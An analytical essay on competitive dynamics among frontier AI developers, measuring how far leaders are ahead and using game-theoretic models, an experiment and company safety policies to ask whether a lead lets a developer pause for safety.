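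OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. On 31 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which replaced o1 at the top of Epoch's index. Going by release dates, Google led for 16 days. But o3 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and if the version OpenAI announced in December was about as good as the one it released, OpenAI never lost the lead. Who was ahead depends on which milestone is used, as it does for the intercontinental missile.

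OpenAI had announced o3, but outsiders know much less about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026 after internal tests. Suppose a rival released an equally capable model three months after those tests. A comparison of release dates would leave out the shelved model and put the rival first, even though OpenAI would have had such a model for three months and could have used it in its own research.

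Epoch can score only models with enough public results, and it warns that the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. It lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no score. Epoch therefore thinks it may underestimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. That seems right as long as open developers release their models soon after training, since they have less to gain from withholding them.

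Safety delays would make the problem worse. A careful leader that tests each model for three months before release looks three months less advanced than it is. Its rivals might relax, or they might hurry because they believe they are about to win. The leader also can't see what its rivals have in their laboratories. A company that appears to have a seven-week lead over another American company may be two months behind or four months ahead.

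### The difference in computing power

Developers with very different resources can produce similar models. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, the model that CAISI considered its equal. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, but was trained with only about 1 per cent as much computing power. Epoch describes its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but the difference is too large to be only an error in the estimates.

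A follower can match a model from half a year ago quite cheaply, partly because methods improve and perhaps partly through distillation. But it may not be able to take the lead for the same money. Once AI systems do most of the research, a developer's chips will limit how many of those systems it can run, so an advantage that hardly affects today's scores could become much larger.

Qian argues that China is mainly short of advanced chips and memory. The country generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't use the extra power for AI without the chips. In November, Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to chips.

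If Gan's model is roughly right, this shortage means that Chinese developers might need more than the seven months they are behind to catch up with an American leader that halted. Another American company would not face the shortage and is only weeks behind.

### The space race or the bomb

The top companies' leads over open and Chinese models are at the lower end of Bostrom's range of a few months to a few years, and their leads over each other are often shorter than a few months.

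| Pair | Measured lag | Closest of Bostrom's six gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Top company and the next | Usually weeks, sometimes over three months | Human spaceflight (1 month), satellites and intercontinental missiles (4 months) |
| Closed and open models | 4 to 8 months | Satellites and intercontinental missiles (4 months) |
| American and Chinese developers | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Satellites and intercontinental missiles (4 months) |

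All three pairs are closer to the space race than to the bomb. Even the longest Chinese lag, 14 months, is less than half of the 36 months Bostrom gives for the fusion bomb. GPT-4's year at the top is the only recent lead close to 14 months. However, most of the lags for open and Chinese models fall between four and 36 months, where Bostrom's list has no cases. These lags would fit better with some of the alternative milestones, such as the ten months between the first Soviet and the first American in orbit.

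Under the stricter limit from the previous section, the leader must finish before the follower reaches the crossover. If the last stage of the takeoff takes three months, as in Bostrom's example, a company seven weeks ahead would finish about six weeks too late, even without delaying. American companies seven months ahead of China could delay for up to four months, provided that they all did so.

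Bostrom's table and the current measurements record different kinds of gap. He dates single thresholds, such as the first test of a fission bomb, which each country crosses once. Epoch and the government institutes compare successive products on a scale that keeps rising, so the leader's position is tested again every few weeks. A developer seven months behind has a slightly older version of almost everything the leader has, unlike a country that was four years late with the bomb, which had no bomb in the meantime.

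AI does have some thresholds, but they are no easier to date than the hydrogen bomb. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Moonshot had therefore reached the milestone by July 2026 if a single success is enough, but not if the model has to succeed more often than not.

The crossover is the threshold that matters most for Bostrom's argument, and the lags between products may be a poor predictor of how far apart companies will reach it. If developers get there through the same steady improvements that raise their scores now, the second company should follow the first within weeks or months. If getting there takes an idea that one company finds and keeps secret, the gap could be as long as those for the bombs, even though the two companies had been releasing nearly equal models until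 then.

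## Whether a leader would use its lead for safety

A leader with months to spare can use them to work on safety, to pull further ahead or to sell what it has built. Bostrom took the model of this choice in Box 13 of *Superintelligence* from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which examines how careful a team would be if every precaution slowed it down.

### Why the runner-up sets the limit

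Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

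Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Its chance of avoiding disaster would then be just under s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up gains by undercutting the leader if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

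The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with a two-sentence explanation. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the payoffs needed to derive it.

The original model's scale has no units, and the conversion into months is added here. Suppose full safety takes 12 months of work, and each month adds a twelfth of it. A six-month lead then means Δ is one half. With an enmity of 1, the leader spends six months on safety and reaches half of full safety. If it tried to spend nine months, the runner-up could win by spending just under three, which would give the runner-up almost a 25 per cent chance of success instead of none.

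With an enmity of one half, the same leader makes its AI fully safe. The runner-up could still win the race by spending just under six months on safety, which would give its AI almost a 50 per cent chance of being safe. But the runner-up does just as well by letting the leader win, because the leader's AI is certain to be safe and a rival's safe AI is worth half as much to the runner-up as its own.

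| Lead | Safety work at enmity 1 | Chance of a safe AI | Safety work at enmity ½ | Chance of a safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.6 months | 13% | 3.2 months | 27% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 25% | 6 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 50% | 12 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 100% | 12 months | 100% |

At an enmity of 1, the leader spends exactly its lead on safety, the limit set by the inequality D < L. At an enmity of one half, it spends up to twice its lead. That would be reckless against a careless rival, but here the runner-up also spends time on safety, six months in the six-month case.

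The figures for an enmity of one half are the best case. If the runner-up is ready to win with no precautions, even though it would regret winning that way, the leader can spend only its six-month lead on safety. Any amount from six to twelve months is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues report only the safest of these equilibria, which is the most reasonable one to expect if the runner-up understands its own interests, but a leader may not want to rely on that.

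The model may also overstate how careful leaders would be. It assumes that a lead is useful only for winning and for safety, so the leader spends every month it can spare on safety. A real company could use the same months to earn money or to build a better product.

### Making a rival's success less bad

In the model, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. Bostrom therefore suggests that projects should own stakes in each other. He also argues that the prize is large enough to share, because the observable universe has more than one galaxy for every living person. He thinks most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. A project with this preference has little reason to fear coming second, as long as it trusts the winner to share.

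Bova and colleagues studied a formal way to share, the *windfall clause*, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and the teams' enmity towards the causes that receive it is w, their enmity towards each other falls to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τw)

If teams with an enmity of 1 promise half the prize to causes they like fairly well (w = 0.2), their enmity falls to 0.56, and a leader six months ahead can spend 10.8 months on safety instead of six. Bova and colleagues found that joining such a pledge is often in a team's own interest, especially when the race is dangerous, because a smaller share of the prize can be worth more if disaster is less likely.

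The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. They also have to believe that the winner will pay, and courts might be unable to make a company with a decisive strategic advantage do so.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk of disaster when teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners. The table uses their formulas with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2. If full safety delays a team by 12 months, the teams' capabilities are spread over 24 months, and the average lead is eight months with two teams and four months with five.

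| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams increase the risk for different reasons in different rows. When teams know nothing, each has a chance of 1/n of winning among n equally careful teams. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises that chance by x/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, so it costs x/n. The two effects balance at

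s = μ / (en)

With more teams, each has less to lose by taking risks, because it probably won't win. When teams know each other's capabilities, extra teams do harm by shortening the lead.

Information is harmful in the model because it lets teams choose when to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it finds it is weak, and teams that know everyone's capabilities cut safety if the race is close. Teams that know nothing have neither reason to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this no-information case when they wrote, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. The case is much less like 2026, when a company can compare its released models with everyone else's within weeks.

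Bostrom overstates both results in Box 13. He writes that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario, and that the models are "unequivocal" that information is bad. But if teams know only their own capability and μ is above about 7.3, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams then take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. This exception hardly matters in practice, since the risk is below 2.5 per cent with either number of teams.

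The exception for information is larger. With two teams, and enmity and μ both at one half, the risk is 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if they know both teams' capabilities. A weak team that can see its rival is equally weak does not need to cut safety to compete. Armstrong and colleagues mention both exceptions in their paper.

All these results depend on each team choosing its safety level only once. This is a serious limitation for a model of pausing, because a team that learns it is ahead cannot slow down, watch its rival and speed up again if necessary.

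### A leader that races first and pauses later

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each develop AI at a speed from 0 to 1 and can change that speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. While the more advanced AI is above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment and end both companies' profits.

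The economists describe two ways the companies might behave. In the first, both always race. In the second, the follower races, while the leader advances a chosen distance past the threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety does. By then the leader has used up its whole lead, and it may have taken some risk before pausing.

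Which behaviour lasts depends on how dangerous racing is. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a lower rate, β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing from the threshold in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two limits.

| Effective hazard | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
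| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed of racing. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, the growth rate of each company's profits rises by the lower limit, so they prefer to race if the danger is below that limit. A company that slows down alone gives up more, because it loses the growth from its own progress while its rival's progress still hurts it. It will slow down alone only if the danger exceeds the upper limit.

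Between the limits, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a company slightly ahead of its rival considers slowing down until the rival catches up. Slowing down is the leader's best choice if the rival will then pace as well. But if the rival will race regardless, slowing down earns the leader about 1.5 per cent less than racing, so the leader races.

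Companies interested only in profit might pause, which is encouraging because a company that also cared about everyone else's losses would have more reason to. But the leader keeps racing if safety is too far behind, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the existing AI would stay dangerous throughout. A leader may therefore be least willing to pause when it has the most safety work left to do.

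Information has the opposite effect here from the one in Box 13. Companies can pace each other only if each would notice the other speeding up. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed and companies keep new models secret for six months. A company that secretly raced would gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before its rival could respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for intermediate levels of danger, pacing breaks down once the delay in noticing is too long. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that delay.

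The two models reach different results because they allow different responses. A team that has to set its safety level in advance can use news about a rival only to decide whether to cut corners, while a team that can respond later can use it to make its own restraint depend on the rival's. AI companies can speed up or slow down, so the second model seems closer to their situation, at least until a takeoff becomes too fast for them to react.

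### People who fell behind in a laboratory race

Both models assume that teams calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead tested how people behave. They recruited 338 participants online and matched them in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won a 100-point prize.

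A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. The evidence is weak. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Fernández Domingos and Han found it in an exploratory analysis, after the data did not support their two preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, and neither did a player's general taste for risk.

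The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates point slightly towards more Unsafe choices with a larger lead, rather than fewer. A leader that got ahead by taking risks may therefore not become careful afterwards.

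The rules may partly explain the effect of falling behind. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to win risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment doesn't show how players would respond to the threat of a disaster that ruined both. They might have been more careful, or they might have felt that caution was useless if the other player was reckless.

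### What the leader believes

A leader acts on the lead it thinks it has. For example, Bostrom writes that the Allies would probably not have built the atomic bomb so quickly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one. The Americans on the Manhattan Project were racing Germany, which was never in a position to overtake them. The next project to finish was the Soviet one, 49 months later.

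In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos soon afterwards because he no longer saw a reason for the work. Almost everyone else stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States was still at war with Japan, so its leaders had another use for the weapon. But the case suggests that people who speed up a project out of fear will not necessarily slow it down when the fear goes away.

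Overestimating a lead can be more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose a leader has a true lead of six months, an enmity of 1 and a rival that takes no precautions, and that full safety again takes 12 months. If the leader knows its lead, its AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If it thinks the lead is one month, it spends only one month on safety, and the chance falls to 8 per cent. If it thinks the lead is 12 months, it is still working when the rival finishes, and a disaster is certain.

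A leader that is unsure of its lead might therefore plan for the shorter one. If the lead is equally likely to be five or seven months, spending five months on safety gives a 42 per cent chance of success. Spending seven gives only 29 per cent, because the rival wins half the time. But a leader may do better to gamble on the longer lead if the shorter one would leave much less time for safety. If the lead is equally likely to be three or nine months, spending three gives a 25 per cent chance of success and spending nine gives 37.5 per cent.

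The time a leader can spend on safety also depends on how dangerous the runner-up thinks a careless AI would be. The model in Box 13 assumes that everyone agrees on this. If the runner-up instead thinks an AI built without any precautions would have a 20 per cent chance of being safe, a leader with a six-month lead and an enmity of one half can spend only nine months on safety, rather than 12, before the runner-up prefers to undercut it. Convincing the runner-up of the danger would give this leader three more months for safety without lengthening its lead.

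Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might also strike first if it believes it is losing the race. Bostrom adds that the leader, expecting this, might attack even earlier.

### What companies have promised

Anthropic, a leading AI company, has made its promise to pause depend on its lead. Until 2026, its policy on catastrophic risks set out the safeguards that models would need at each level of capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

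Anthropic dropped that general promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still recommends strict standards for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

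One of the exceptions in the appendix to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applies if the company has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic's working test for such a model is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In that situation, the company would require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

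This is very close to the argument from lead times, but Anthropic does not say how many months make a lead significant or what counts as "soon". It decides for itself whether it has such a lead, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know. The top company is usually only weeks ahead of the next, and rivals keep their best models private, so clear evidence of a long lead would be hard to get and the promise may never apply.

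Anthropic can still pause without a lead. It writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in August 2026 it halted some of its riskier work. But saying it would consider a pause is a much weaker commitment than requiring one.

The change was controversial. In a post defending the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", one of the people at Anthropic responsible for the change gives the company's earlier caveats as context. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the company could always revise the policy, and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people a different impression. A commenter on the post quotes an earlier description of such commitments that says developers will delay "if needed", and thinks it would be odd to read this as excluding cases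 in which other companies don't delay.

Anthropic (2026) revised the policy again on 2 April, publishing version 3.1 five weeks after version 3.0, because readers had found two passages unclear. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Anthropic to recognise a significant lead and to keep the clause until it has one.

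In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If the leader's nearest rival kept such a promise, the leader would gain time without getting further ahead, because its closest competitor would then be the project in third place. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival's values were good enough, and rivals rarely think highly of each other's values.

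OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce that it was relaxing them, and it promised to stay more protective than the other developer. Both companies' policies thus allow a competitor's weaker safeguards to affect their own.

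### Slowing down together

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone given the intense competition. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

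In September, Dario Amodei made his own case for pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh write that Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These statements fit the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which everyone prefers pacing but nobody wants to start alone. They are also easy to make, and a company that intended to race would have reason to make them too, since it would gain if its rivals slowed down first. Critics add that government limits on development could protect the leading companies from new competitors.

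The US government has not offered to slow AI companies down. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. The Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. American officials also fear that a slowdown at home would let China take the lead.

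Gan estimates that, in the scenario from his other papers, a common speed limit set to serve three companies' joint interests would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4. If only one company follows the limit, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the chance only to about 54 per cent.

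The companies race because each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. At racing speed, a month's delay would lower the total hazard, Gan's measure of danger added up over the takeoff, by 0.083. Without the contest for first place, a company would accept that delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, so the contest must account for the difference. But this is partly built in, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the companies race at the speed he had assumed. His result follows from that speed, so it can't be used to estimate how strongly real companies want to be first.

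Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the race to the coordinated pace. If every company published its discoveries at once, nobody could get ahead, so nobody would have a reason to hurry. Bostrom feared the opposite in his paper on openness, because a company with no lead over its rivals has no time to pause. Gan assumes that publication is instant and complete. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some work private, which would restore the reward for being first while still helping rivals catch up.

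### Whether a pause should depend on a lead

The best reason to tie a pause to a lead is that pausing without one may put a more careless project in front. A company that pauses with a rival two weeks behind gives the world two more weeks, and then has less influence over what happens next. A company might also break a promise to pause without a lead, because investors, staff and governments would press it to. It is more likely to keep a promise that applies only when it can pause without falling behind.

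But in a close race, no company has a significant lead, so none has to stop, however dangerous its systems become. Each can truthfully say that its rivals would continue. The condition also gives a cautious company a reason to race, since it needs a lead before it can pause. If its rivals respond by speeding up, it may end up with more advanced AI and no extra time to make it safe.

The argument about careless rivals also overlooks how a leader's pause might influence its rival. Going first improves safety only to the extent that the leader's hurried AI is safer than the rival's would be. Suppose the leader's has a 30 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's has 20 per cent, but the chance would be 90 per cent if both built slowly. If the rival would never pause, a leader that cared only about safety should go ahead. But if there is more than a one in seven chance that the leader's pause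 would persuade the rival to join in, pausing is safer. These numbers are invented, and a leader that strongly preferred its own victory would need a higher chance, but it would still have to consider the rival's response as well as the size of its lead.

A company could instead make its pause depend on what its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh show that two companies can keep pace with safety if each promises to race as soon as the other does and both earn more by pacing than by racing. Anthropic has a similar commitment. It aims to follow its own recommendations for the industry whenever it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them. Such a promise can work even if the companies are only a week apart, but each needs to know what the others are building before they release it.
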